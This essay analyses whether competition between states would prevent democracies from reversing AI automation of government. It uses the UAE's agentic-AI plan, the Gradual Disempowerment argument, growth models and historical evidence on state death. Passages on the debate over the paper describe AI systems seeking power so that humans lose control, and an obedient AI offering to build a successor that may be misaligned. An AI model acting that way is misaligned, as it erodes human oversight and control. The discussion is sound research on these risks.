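# Interstate competition as a limit on reversing AI automation of government

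## What a reversal is, and how rivals could punish it

Automating government means transferring official work, such as granting permits, paying benefits or auditing tax returns, from human officials to AI systems. A reversal returns some or all of that work to human officials. Voters might demand one because they distrust the AI systems' decisions or want a person to argue with, and in a democracy they could elect a government that promises it. Competition from other countries is one reason that government might not be able to keep its promise. If neighbouring countries kept running their administrations with AI, and did so faster and more cheaply, the country that went back to human officials might lose investment or military standing until it had little choice but to automate again.

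A country's competitive penalty is what it loses relative to its rivals by keeping or restoring human administration. This penalty bears on the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power. Voters might stop this within the state by electing a government that puts human officials back in charge, but only if the country can bear the penalty.

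### Degrees of automation, degrees of reversal

"AI in government" can mean a chatbot that finds the right form or a system that refuses a pension. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, says governments should establish which decisions a machine can make entirely, which need human review and which must remain human-led. These categories give three degrees of automation, and reversal means something different for each.

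- AI drafts and an official decides. The software searches the file, summarises it and perhaps proposes an answer. A reversal here means that officials do the searching and writing themselves again, which is probably the change voters care about least.
- AI decides and an official reviews. The system produces an outcome, and a person can confirm, change or reject it before it takes effect. To reverse this, a government has its officials reach their own decisions from the file, whether or not it keeps AI for the drafting.
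- AI decides alone. No person looks at the case unless someone complains. A government can reverse this partly, by adding review, or go all the way back to officials who decide for themselves.

Dubai's electricity and water utility, DEWA, uses AI that acts alone. According to *DEWA transforms 76% of services to agentic AI within 90 days* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, the utility used to rely on 16 coordinators to assign technical notifications about the power and water supply. Software now classifies each notification and follows it through to resolution, day and night. Reversing this would mean paying 16 salaries again, plus more for the night shift. Mishandling a notification is also much less serious than wrongly refusing someone a pension. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) argues that in India, where welfare already runs largely on digital systems, agents could identify cases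 and recommend action, but an agent that cancels benefits on its own could magnify the harm from errors of identification.

One scheme can combine several degrees of automation. Abu Dhabi has worked with the American company OpenAI to convert some of its regulations into a form that software can apply, starting with food imports. Gulf News reported in *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative* that the system can process routine cases autonomously in minutes, where manual review took days, while officials review complex ones. The government does not intend the system to make autonomous decisions that materially affect a person's rights or access to essential services. Officials remain responsible for final decisions, which for routine permits presumably means answering for the rules the system applies, since they don't review each permit.

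Any law meant to secure a reversal is loose in the same way. A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a person must make or confirm an official decision, and European law already contains some rules of this kind. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on what counts as confirming. An official who confirms 1,000 outcomes in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each. That could satisfy a weak rule at almost no cost while leaving AI in charge in practice. The reversals that do most to change who decides also need the most staff, so the claim that a country cannot afford "a reversal" means little unless we know which reversal is meant.

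### How a gap abroad could become pressure at home

The argument that rivals would punish a reversal has three steps. First, human administration puts the country at a disadvantage to its automated rivals in cost, speed or force. Second, that disadvantage harms the country through some channel. Third, the harm leads the government to abandon the reversal.

The most familiar channel is exit, in which money, firms or people move to another jurisdiction. Some governments already court investors with administrative speed. The free-zone authority of Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, has an assistant called OneClick that takes an investor from a business idea through identity checks and payment to a licence in a single conversation, as WAM reported in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). A founder who can register anywhere might well compare this service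 with a jurisdiction where registration takes a month of paperwork.

Market discipline is the pressure that lenders and currency traders put on a government by raising its interest rates, withdrawing funding or driving down its exchange rate. Bondholders would not normally react to slow permits, but they might react if the wages of tens of thousands of rehired officials widened the deficit enough.

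A gap can also weaken a state militarily if a rival's ministries buy equipment and respond to a crisis faster than human offices can. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025), Keegan McBride, a policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, argues that defence will depend increasingly on governments that can make better decisions faster.

Pressure can also come from voters, including those who asked for the reversal. Kurt Knutsson, a columnist for Fox News, predicted that once one government delivers faster services with AI, people elsewhere will ask why theirs cannot. He offered no evidence for this, and the comparison could also give voters a new argument for human officials, for example if a neighbour's AI system wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits.

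Any of these steps can fail. The gap may be very small if the delays people notice come from a shortage of inspectors rather than from the work the AI would do. There may be no channel through which a real gap puts pressure on the government. A pensioner, for example, does not emigrate because her claim took three weeks instead of three minutes. Or the government may relieve the pressure by other means, such as hiring more staff, cutting a tax or simplifying the rule that made the work slow.

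A level cost is a one-time, lasting reduction in output or capacity. A growth cost is a reduction in the yearly growth rate, so the gap with rivals keeps widening. Suppose a country loses 1 percent of its output once and then grows at its rival's pace. After 25 years, it is still 1 percent behind. If it instead grows at 1.8 percent a year while its rival grows at 2 percent, it is about 5 percent behind by then and still falling further. Voters could knowingly accept the 1 percent loss in exchange for human government. The growth cost is harder to accept in advance because nobody can tell them how large the loss will become.

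Obstacles at home, as well as pressure from abroad, could defeat a reversal. A utility that had let its coordinators go would have to find and train new ones even if no other country had automated anything. This suggests attributing an obstacle to competition only if it would disappear once every other country reversed too. Lost expertise and long supplier contracts would remain, so they count as domestic obstacles.

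Automating government is separate from racing to build stronger AI. According to McBride, the United States leads at the technological frontier but lacks a clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy, while the European Union includes some of the world's leading digital governments, such as Estonia and Denmark, but has no competitive AI champions of its own. A country could therefore return benefit claims to human officials while its companies continued training frontier models. Arguments about the danger of losing the AI race do not automatically apply to decisions about automating government.

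### The Emirates' plan to automate half of government

Like theorists, the government of the United Arab Emirates openly says that states compete through automation, and it has set itself a deadline.

On 23 April 2026 the UAE cabinet announced that it would move 50 percent of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The National, in *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026), defined AI agents as autonomous systems that can make decisions and achieve specific goals with limited supervision. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can also check the documents, take the payment and issue the licence. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" in the Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic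 AI*. He added that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they made the change. This gives them a personal reason to automate a function even where the public gains little.

The official reasons include lower costs and faster service, but officials also repeatedly cite international rank. In May the prime minister said the ambition was "to be the world's leading government in adopting Agentic AI", according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* quotes Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's task force, calling it a "national, sovereign, and strategic undertaking". Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, made the point most plainly at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials.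 He argued that early adopters are poised to lead global indexes of governance and competitiveness, while governments that fall behind risk a widening capability gap, according to the Dubai Media Office's summary of his speech in *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*.

Al Olama's claim is close to the first link of the chain, and his "widening" gap would be a growth cost. But it is a forecast by a minister promoting his own programme. A lower place in an index is also not a penalty in itself, since a country can fall in a ranking without losing any firms. The investment figures do not settle the matter either. When the cabinet approved its strategy for agentic AI on 25 November, it also reviewed data that ranked the country ninth in the world for inflows of foreign direct investment, with 177 billion dirhams in 2025, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed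 bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The agentic plan cannot have attracted those inflows, because they came before it was announced in April, though two decades of earlier digital services may have helped.

The UAE's federal government has so far mostly built the means to automate its work. It has begun a training programme for 80,000 employees and launched four agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support, which it says largely help staff work faster. In August a national committee issued a guide under which an agent should obtain the user's consent before acting, and in October the government opened a laboratory to test services before wide release, according to the Urdu edition of WAM's October progress report (2026). The November strategy added FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. Two days later, Gokulan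 (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 technology partners had joined the platform. Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

The more tangible results come from individual emirates. Abu Dhabi's TAMM app renews certain licences and medical appointments without a new request each time. WAM reported in October that AI processes 95 percent of TAMM requests, but the figure does not show how many of them a person also reviews. By DEWA's own figures, its customers now activate electricity and water in about two minutes instead of eight, which saves 21,000 hours a year over some 210,000 activations. Much of that is presumably the customers' own time. By December DEWA had declared all 21 of its services agentic, but the word covers all three degrees of automation. One example in WAM's *DEWA transforms 100% of services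 into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026) is an agent that checks the documents in refund applications to streamline review and approval, which is much closer to drafting than to deciding alone.

The federal target has the same ambiguity, and its wording has softened. The April text promised autonomous decision-making. In August, the official Huda Al Hashimi used the formula "Human leads, AI enables", as the news agency ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The November strategy refers to "models supported by Agentic AI". Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the firm Reem Finance, had told Computer Weekly that 50 percent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, and that trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If the Emirates reach their target through AI-assisted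 services, a country that restored human decisions and kept AI for drafting would lag behind them by much less than the headline suggests. The gap would grow if the Emirates then let AI make large numbers of decisions autonomously.

The plan may still put pressure on others. Ranjan thinks other Gulf states will probably feel compelled to match it. Ruba Al Hassan, an Abu Dhabi official, told Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, that delegations from Europe and South Asia often ask how the emirate got its departments to cooperate. Rashid attributes this partly to the emirate's authority to require them to take part. Visiting governments may be able to buy the same software, but they would find it hard to copy that authority. The Emirates are also a federation of hereditary monarchies, with no national election in which voters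 could replace the cabinet, so voters in the country that others may try to match could not force a reversal.

Outside the Gulf, policy analysts have made the competitive case in more general terms. McBride argues that the states best able to transform their bureaucracies with AI, and to export the results, will grow in power and influence, and he calls the transformation inevitable. He supports this with history and scenarios but does not measure what a slower state would lose. In *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) treat the rivalry between the United States and China as a contest of effective governance. They argue that states whose institutions fit their era badly tend to fall into long decline, as the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union did. They acknowledge that this is a subjective judgment and that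 quite different kinds of state have prospered under the same conditions. In their view, institutions need to be capable and legitimate. Well-staffed human offices might be both, and a government that kept machine decisions after its voters had rejected them could lose legitimacy.

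## The argument that competition selects for automated states

Officials like Al Olama and analysts like McBride expect automated governments to pull ahead of the rest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who see this as a danger, make the fullest argument for it in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states will hand their work over to AI because those that don't will lose ground to those that do. If they are right, an election could delay the automation of government but probably couldn't stop it permanently.

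### Why a state might have to automate

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep a state working for them. They do so deliberately, for example by voting. They also do so without trying, because the state depends on their taxes and labour, so a government that treats them badly enough harms itself. AI could remove that dependence. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. They could still vote, but they would have less leverage to back up their votes.

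Competition pushes states in this direction even when their citizens object. That part of the argument has four premises:

- AI can do much of a state's work faster, more cheaply or better than people can.
- A state that goes on relying on people for this work falls behind its rivals in wealth or military strength.
- A state cannot stay behind for long. It either copies its rivals or loses its place to them.
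- If only some countries limit AI, economic strength shifts to the countries that don't, and the strongest economies end up where people have the least power.

Even if AI is better at the work, a state that leaves the work to people won't necessarily fall behind, because much of what a state does has little to do with its power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call successful AI adoption a determining factor in national strength, but their reasons are mostly about the wider economy and the armed forces. They argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's economic power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. A country that gave pension claims back to officials would keep its chips, factories and drones, so the premise that a state falls behind by refusing AI is much more plausible when the whole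 economy refuses it than when a benefits office does.

The claim that nobody can stay behind for long is also unclear, because falling behind has different consequences for companies, ministers and countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at all levels to come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and expect those who resist to lose out eventually to those who don't. A company that falls behind loses its customers and closes. But a minister who resists automation after voters have demanded a reversal may keep her job by doing so. A country that falls behind usually survives, though it may lose influence or its government may decide to copy a neighbour. In the extreme case, another state absorbs it. All of these outcomes could count as selection, but only absorption would take the choice away from voters entirely.

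The fourth premise bears most directly on laws that reserve decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that require human oversight of key decisions and limit AI autonomy in important domains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with nearly all of their argument, doubts that such rules would hold. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he predicts that they would be expensive, hard to enforce and under "extreme competitive pressure across jurisdictions". He also asks how human oversight would help when the overseers know that the AI makes better decisions and that they could be replaced if they slow things down.

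These two complaints apply to different laws, though. Rivals gain almost nothing by doing without a rule if its overseers approve whatever the system proposes. The competitive argument starts to apply when overseers study the file and sometimes refuse, because the rule then takes time and adds to the salary bill.

Mowshowitz also concedes that, at current levels of technology, countries have a great deal of surplus to sacrifice, and their institutions survive because even doing a terrible job is good enough. He expects AI to make competition much fiercer and use up that surplus. But if he is right about the present, a country could keep quite inefficient human offices for now, and the argument depends on how quickly the surplus disappears.

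### Older theories of competition between states

The idea that rivalry decides which technologies a society ends up with predates concern about AI. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who in 2015 named it "military–economic adaptationism". Dafoe wanted to preserve part of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society chooses its technology. Scholars mostly used the label "determinist" to dismiss one another, on the grounds that people design, fund and sometimes ban machines.

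In Dafoe's mechanism, people choose their society's technologies and institutions, but some choices bring more wealth or military force than others. Societies that make weaker choices lose to the stronger ones or imitate them. After enough rounds, the technologies and institutions that remain look inevitable, even though people chose each of them.

He adds that whether people or competition seem to be in control depends on the scale at which one looks. A historian of one ministry over ten years will find officials arguing and choosing, while a historian of all states over three centuries may find that they converged. Both can be right, and this matters a lot for a reversal, because a country might keep human officials for a generation even if competition selects for automated states in the very long run. Dafoe gives no timescale for his mechanism, and voters would care greatly whether it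 takes 15 years or 150.

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024), whose work Kulveit and colleagues also discuss, apply this reasoning to the internal structure of states. Competitive pressure favours different ways of organising a state depending on the technology of the time. When armies needed millions of soldiers and factories needed millions of workers, a state had good reason to keep a large population healthy, schooled and reasonably loyal. On this view, democracies may have prospered partly because people were useful. If a technology made people less useful, the same pressure could work against them.

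Spruyt's *Institutional selection in international relations* (1994) made a similar case about the sovereign territorial state. Such states rationalised their economies, such as by standardising weights and measures, and this went together with a greater capacity to wage war. Their institutions gave them an advantage over other forms of political organisation. How often competition has removed the losers is a historical question. But the advantage Spruyt describes came from a state's institutions as a whole. Putting officials back in charge of planning permits is a far smaller change, and a government that does so keeps its currency, tax base and army.

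In all of these theories, the pressure can arise even if no state is aggressive. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any authority above states. Each state has to protect itself against threats that can appear unexpectedly, and it can't be sure others will help, so it tries to preserve its power relative to other states. A country under human administration could therefore grow richer every year and still feel threatened because a rival was growing richer faster.

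### Two teams, one of which keeps humans in charge

In the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the paper illustrated the argument with a simple thought experiment. Two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, compete, with humans in charge of both at the start. The humans in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same, provided that they are certain to remain in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicts that A survives, with its humans no longer in power.

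If the two teams are otherwise equal, B cannot do better than A, because A's AI can use any plan open to B's AI, as well as plans that B's condition rules out. But B might do only slightly worse, or equally well if the strongest plan leaves humans in charge. Even a tiny shortfall leads to extinction in the model because only one team can survive.

In the main reply, the critic first challenged that rule by asking why both teams can't survive. Countries of very different strength exist side by side, and Belgium has not had to match Germany's strength to survive as a country. The critic proposed asking how much power B loses relative to A, and whether that loss continues or happens only once.

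He then reworked the model with two AI companies. Company B wants its own humans to control as many resources as possible, while company A wants power only for the AI systems that descend from its own. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and the leader takes everything. If both companies already know how to make AI do what its owners intend, B's AI can seek power the same way A's does while leaving the final say over resources to people, so B wins almost half the time.

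If they don't know how, B might stop for a month to work on it. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the probability that B's humans win and remain in control is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six, down from one in two. That is a large loss, but B takes it only once, and someone who rejects the winner-takes-all rule can regard it as leaving B with a smaller team's share rather than destroying B.

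The paper's defender argued that even if developers learned to align AI well, making sure that a particular system was aligned would still take substantial resources, and people willing to skip the checks would win. An obedient AI might offer to build a successor that has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned but would let its owners beat their rivals. He expected some owners to accept, and the same offer could come again with the next generation of systems.

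David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has granted part of the objection. He credits Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that AI agents aligned to one person or organisation will at some stage naturally start working on disempowerment themselves. Company B would then have help finding cheap ways to keep its humans in control.

This helps a country that wants a reversal less than it might seem to. The critic's low-burden form of control leaves decisions to AI, which he explicitly accepted as long as people determine who benefits. But voters who want a person to decide their disability claims need an official for every claim, every year, and a single month of safety research would not remove that need.

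Another commenter uses two companies to illustrate the cost of employing a human. Company A spends $5,000 a month on one human and another $5,000 on five AI workers. Company B spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. If a human and an AI worker produce the same amount, B gets ten units of work and A gets six. Investors back B, which cuts its prices until A goes bankrupt.

A state staffed like company A would pay about two-thirds more for the same administrative work, but administration is only a small part of an economy. If the automated version cost 3 percent of national output, the human version would cost about 5 percent, and the country could not spend that extra 2 percent on anything else. That would be a lot of money, but investors could not close the country down over it.

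### A cost that stays level and a cost that grows

Both sides of this debate are really arguing about the difference between a level cost and a growth cost. A short formula shows how much hangs on it. Take two countries of equal size and let one of them restore human administration. Its size relative to its rival after t years is

R(t) = (1 − c) · e^(−gt)

Here c is the level cost as a share of output, and g is the yearly growth cost as a decimal, so half a percentage point is 0.005. The number e, about 2.718, accounts for compounding.

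| Cost of the reversal | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level cost of 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Level cost of 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Growth cost of 0.5 points a year | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Growth cost of 2 points a year | 82% | 61% | 37% |

A level cost of 10 percent would be about as bad as a severe depression in the year it arrived, while a growth cost of half a percentage point a year would barely be visible at first. After 21 years, countries with either cost would be equally far behind, and from then on the one with the growth cost would be worse off. A country growing half a point slower than its rival takes about 139 years to fall to half its rival's size, and one growing two points slower takes about 35.

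So whether competition could defeat a reversal depends on the strong form of the second premise, that a state relying on people falls *further* behind every year. If the gap keeps growing, the country will eventually be unable to reach whatever minimum size it needs to defend itself or keep its firms.

A recurring cost does not necessarily slow growth. If officials' wages take 2 percent of output every year, the country stays 2 percent behind a rival without that cost, but the gap does not widen. The amount a rival can gain by cutting such wages is also limited. If human casework costs 3 percent of national output, AI that did the same work for free would save 3 percent, and further improvements in AI would save nothing more.

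Delay has a similar effect. If human officials approve every new factory a year later than AI would have, each factory still opens, but the country stays one year behind its rival. When both economies grow at 2 percent a year, that makes the country about 2 percent poorer. If AI raised growth to 20 percent, the same delay would make it about 17 percent poorer. The percentage gap would still be constant over time, but it would be much larger. This is probably the best reason to think that human administration will become harder to maintain as AI improves, though it depends on growth that no large economy has yet sustained.

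The gap widens every year only if human administration reduces the country's annual economic growth. That could happen if slow approvals caused investors to drop projects for good, or if founders and researchers kept leaving. It could also happen if automated rivals got better every year at choosing research or planning infrastructure, in ways that raised growth. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect pressure of this kind, but they don't estimate g, and their conclusion requires g to be well above zero.

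Copying can also turn a continuing loss of growth into a limited loss of relative size. A country that lags can buy its rival's machines and learn from its firms, and it has more to learn the further it lags. Suppose it loses half a point of growth a year to human administration but also closes 2 percent of the remaining gap (measured in logarithms) each year by copying. Its size relative to its rival then levels off at 78 percent instead of falling towards zero. This only works if the country can use what it copies. A country that had banned the relevant AI from its whole economy might not be able to, whereas one that had only put officials back in charge of benefits would have no trouble.

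Voters could also change their minds. If a reversal lasts one four-year term and lowers growth by half a point a year, and growth then returns to the rival's rate, the country's output stays about 2 percent lower than it would have been. At two points a year, the loss would be about 8 percent. A trial is therefore affordable in most cases, though it may not teach voters much. Growth varies from year to year by more than half a point for many reasons, so a government could easily miss an effect of that size over four years, or blame the reversal for an unrelated recession.

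Selection can affect the world as a whole without forcing any single country to change course. Suppose one of the two countries in the formula keeps humans in charge for 50 years and grows half a percentage point a year more slowly as a result. Its share of their combined output falls from half to 44 percent. If the gap is two points, its share falls to 27 percent. The country has not been conquered, and its voters still have the government they asked for, but a smaller part of the world economy is under that kind of government. Limits adopted by only some countries could in this way leave the strongest economies where people have the least power, even if every reversal lasts.

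### How hard the leading states have to compete

Even if limiting automation slows growth, that matters only if states respond to it, and critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that they must respond as strongly as the paper implies. Only a few states lead in AI, above all the United States and China, and a few dozen people run those states and their main AI companies. These leaders generally want to keep their power. If their AI systems are trustworthy, they can ask the systems where the competition is heading and learn that it will end with nobody in control. They would then seem to have little reason to keep competing to that point.

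The leading states also deal with each other repeatedly. In a single encounter, each might gain by automating without limit while the other holds back. Over many encounters, a state that broke an understanding could expect its rival to retaliate later, which can make restraint worthwhile for both. It is harder to know whether states could write such restraint into an agreement and check that the others kept it. The critics argue that rivalry among a few governments that remember each other's past conduct puts less pressure on each of them than rivalry among thousands of firms does. The process would also be gradual by definition, which gives governments time to notice it and react.

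The paper's defenders reply that competition happens at many levels at once. A president who wants to slow down still faces an opposition party, a finance ministry that wants savings and companies that lobby for contracts. They accept that an easy way to coordinate might be enough to avoid the trap, but they think governments could enter it knowingly if coordination is hard. Good advice doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Hugo Chávez imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have consulted the best economists in the world.

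Hendrycks and colleagues describe another limit on selection, at least for the strongest states. A government that fears a rival is about to dominate through AI can threaten to sabotage the rival's project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. They believe the AI superpowers are already in roughly this position. A superpower with slow human ministries could then survive without matching its rival's efficiency, as long as it could still make a credible threat. Smaller countries mostly can't make such threats and would have to rely on allies.

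The doubts about competition among leaders are a fairly convincing answer to the claim that all humans will lose control, but they give much less reason to think that voters will keep it. A small group that controls a country's AI could keep power while the rest of the population lost nearly all of its influence, and several critics of the paper consider this the more likely danger. Such a group would have strong reasons to keep command of an automated state but little reason to pay human officials to hear pension appeals. The Emirati cabinet, for example, decides for itself how much its AI agents are allowed to do. In a democracy, the demand for human officials would have to come from voters, and leaders who wanted to refuse could cite foreign competition whether or not employing them would actually slow growth.

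## How strongly competition has selected among states

Competition can prevent a state from reversing AI automation of its government only if rivals punish states that fall behind, and do so soon enough for those governments to care. This can be tested against history, because states have lagged behind one another in weapons, machinery and administration for centuries. Some lost their independence to a stronger neighbour, others copied their rivals out of fear before anyone attacked them, and many simply stayed behind.

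### How often states have died

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead once it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, one state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently. The world had about a third as many states then as now, or roughly 65, so the average state's risk was about 0.5 percent a year. That comes to 2 percent over a four-year term and 12 percent over 25 years. The risk was too high for governments to ignore, but most states still outlasted many governments.

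Location strongly affected which states died, and those caught between rivals were especially vulnerable. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting China and Russia. Diplomatic standing mattered too. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal thinks such slights often preceded invasion. A well-run state could therefore die because of its location while a badly run one survived far from any great power, which weakens the case that conquest selected for good administration. About half the states that died violently after 1816 also later returned, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did.

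After 1945, the violent death of states became rare. North Vietnam absorbed the South in 1975, but Iraq failed to keep Kuwait after invading it in 1990. In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the change to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted, and warns that a shift in American power or preferences could undo that norm. The norm protected some very inefficient governments. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend his borders.

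Other researchers doubt that the norm explains so much. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to seize parts of states remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. Challengers now tend to take small areas with few people and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war. On this evidence, a weak country today is more likely to lose a small area than its independence. Lemke (2025), in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, studied only the developing world and did not reproduce the usual finding. In his data, death became less likely after 1945 only for groups that controlled territory without international recognition. A rich democracy is probably safer than these poorer states, but the norm's protection may not last. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, describes the norm as crumbling after Russia's invasion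 of Ukraine.

The survival of the smallest states is hard for any strong theory of selection to explain. San Marino has about 34,000 inhabitants and has outlived the Papal States, which once surrounded it. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and is still independent. Spruyt argues that so many miniature German and Italian principalities lasted well into the nineteenth century because larger states accepted them as legitimate. They had clear borders and governments that could sign treaties, so other states could deal with them.

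Today's micro-states are the survivors of a much larger group. In northern Italy, two or three hundred self-governing towns ended up inside about a dozen larger city-states. Micro-states can also live on banking or tourism, which a country of 60 million people can't. Still, their survival shows that being militarily weaker than its neighbours is not enough by itself to destroy a state.

### War, tax collectors and territorial states

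The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war shaped European government. In his account, rulers needed soldiers and money to win wars, so they built up tax offices and other central administration. If Tilly was right, military competition favoured effective bureaucracies in particular, which is close to what McBride expects to happen again with AI.

Spruyt accepts that war made governments larger but doesn't think it explains why one kind of state prevailed. Around 1300, territorial kingdoms such as France had serious rivals in city-states such as Venice, which ruled the towns around them, and city-leagues such as the Hansa, which joined trading towns across northern Europe. The cities were often richer. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions had 60 percent more revenue than France. By some estimates Genoa could raise an army of 40,000 in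 1295, while France's standing army after the Hundred Years War numbered about 14,000.

The Hansa's weakness was that nobody could commit all its members to a common policy. Its towns used different currencies, measures and legal codes, and each could refuse to ratify treaties the league had negotiated. When English negotiators asked for a list of member towns, so they would know which ships could claim the league's privileges, the Hansa refused because it feared England would bargain with the towns one by one. Other rulers preferred to deal with territorial rulers, who could make their subjects follow an agreement.

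Some Hansa towns sought the protection of territorial rulers or became independent states, while German princes copied the administration of their stronger neighbours. No single military defeat ended the league. The Italian city-states lasted until Napoleon absorbed them, although they had begun to decline much earlier. Spruyt dates the victory of the territorial state to around the mid-seventeenth century, about 350 years after the contest began.

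This is the best historical evidence that administration can decide which states prevail, but the failure was much more serious than slow paperwork. A country that went back to having human officials process benefit claims could still sign and keep treaties.

Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, question Tilly's claim that war drives rulers to tax more intensively. They argue that rulers always want as much revenue as they can get, whether or not a foreign enemy threatens them. What changes is the cost of collecting it directly. In their model, an imperial centre can accept tribute from a local ruler, who may hold some back, or it can send its own officials. Let T be the amount due, m the share of it that the centre can expect to receive as tribute, and d the fixed cost of direct rule, such as roads, garrisons and tax offices.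 Sending officials brings in more than tribute only if

(1 − m) · T > d

If a ruler is owed 100 in revenue and receives 70, sending officials to collect it is worthwhile only if they cost less than 30. Better transport and communications lower that cost, but war does not. Competition can therefore speed up centralisation only where the extra revenue from direct rule already exceeds its cost.

Butcher and Griffiths compare two states that faced growing competition in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The Oyo Empire in West Africa, where travel and communication were difficult, kept taking tribute. Mysore in southern India had a more developed economy and replaced its tax farmers, the middlemen who collected revenue, with agents who answered to the capital. The two cases show that the same outside pressure can have different results, though they can't prove a general model.

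The model also suggests that governments might adopt AI to save money. If software makes administration much cheaper, a finance ministry will want it even if no other country has it. Much of the pressure against a reversal could then be domestic rather than competitive.

### Copying under threat

Selection can also work without conquest, because a government that sees its rivals growing stronger may copy them long before they attack. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, studied what drove the spread of military technology before the Industrial Revolution. Their dataset covers almost 10,000 years and records which weapons, armour, fortifications and other military technologies each of 373 societies used. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes and the arrival of iron and horse-riding all strongly predicted change in military technology. The size of a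 state and the sophistication of its government played no major role. The researchers describe an "existential pressure" to adopt weapons that had worked for neighbouring societies, but effective cavalry still took several centuries to spread from the steppes to the farming societies to the south.

In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad tested the effect of competition in the industrial era. They followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they measured how quickly the number of units per person was growing. They stopped counting a technology once its heaviest user began to abandon it, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear to be falling behind.

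Their measure of competition is how evenly power was spread among states. They took each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If sᵢ is the share of state i and n is the number of states, then

concentration = √[(Σ sᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Four equal states give a concentration of 0. If one of them has 70 percent of the power and the others have 10 percent each, the value is 0.6, and if one state has all the power, it is 1. Milner and Solstad reason that low concentration is more dangerous for states because neither side in a dispute between close rivals is likely to back down, and slightly better technology may decide the result. When one side is far stronger, the weaker one gives way, and having a few more railways would not change that.

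The data fit this reasoning. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in technology use rose from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. Over a decade, units per person would grow by 72 percent instead of 52 percent. The effect was larger than those of civil war, war between states or a comparable shift towards democracy. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy, increased the effect by about a fifth. The effect also remained after controlling for neighbours' adoption and for military spending.

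To find out which came first, they used Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another that are based on its own past. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse, at lags of one to four years. Two other statistical methods gave broadly similar results. The researchers acknowledge that a Granger test shows order in time and cannot by itself establish a cause.

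They also describe how the pressure worked in Sweden, where parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years and some opponents warned that trains could spread cholera. Sweden was not fighting in the Crimean War, which broke out in October 1853, but its legislators worried about the wider consequences and soon approved large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. It was already well known that trains could move troops, but defence now seemed more urgent. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

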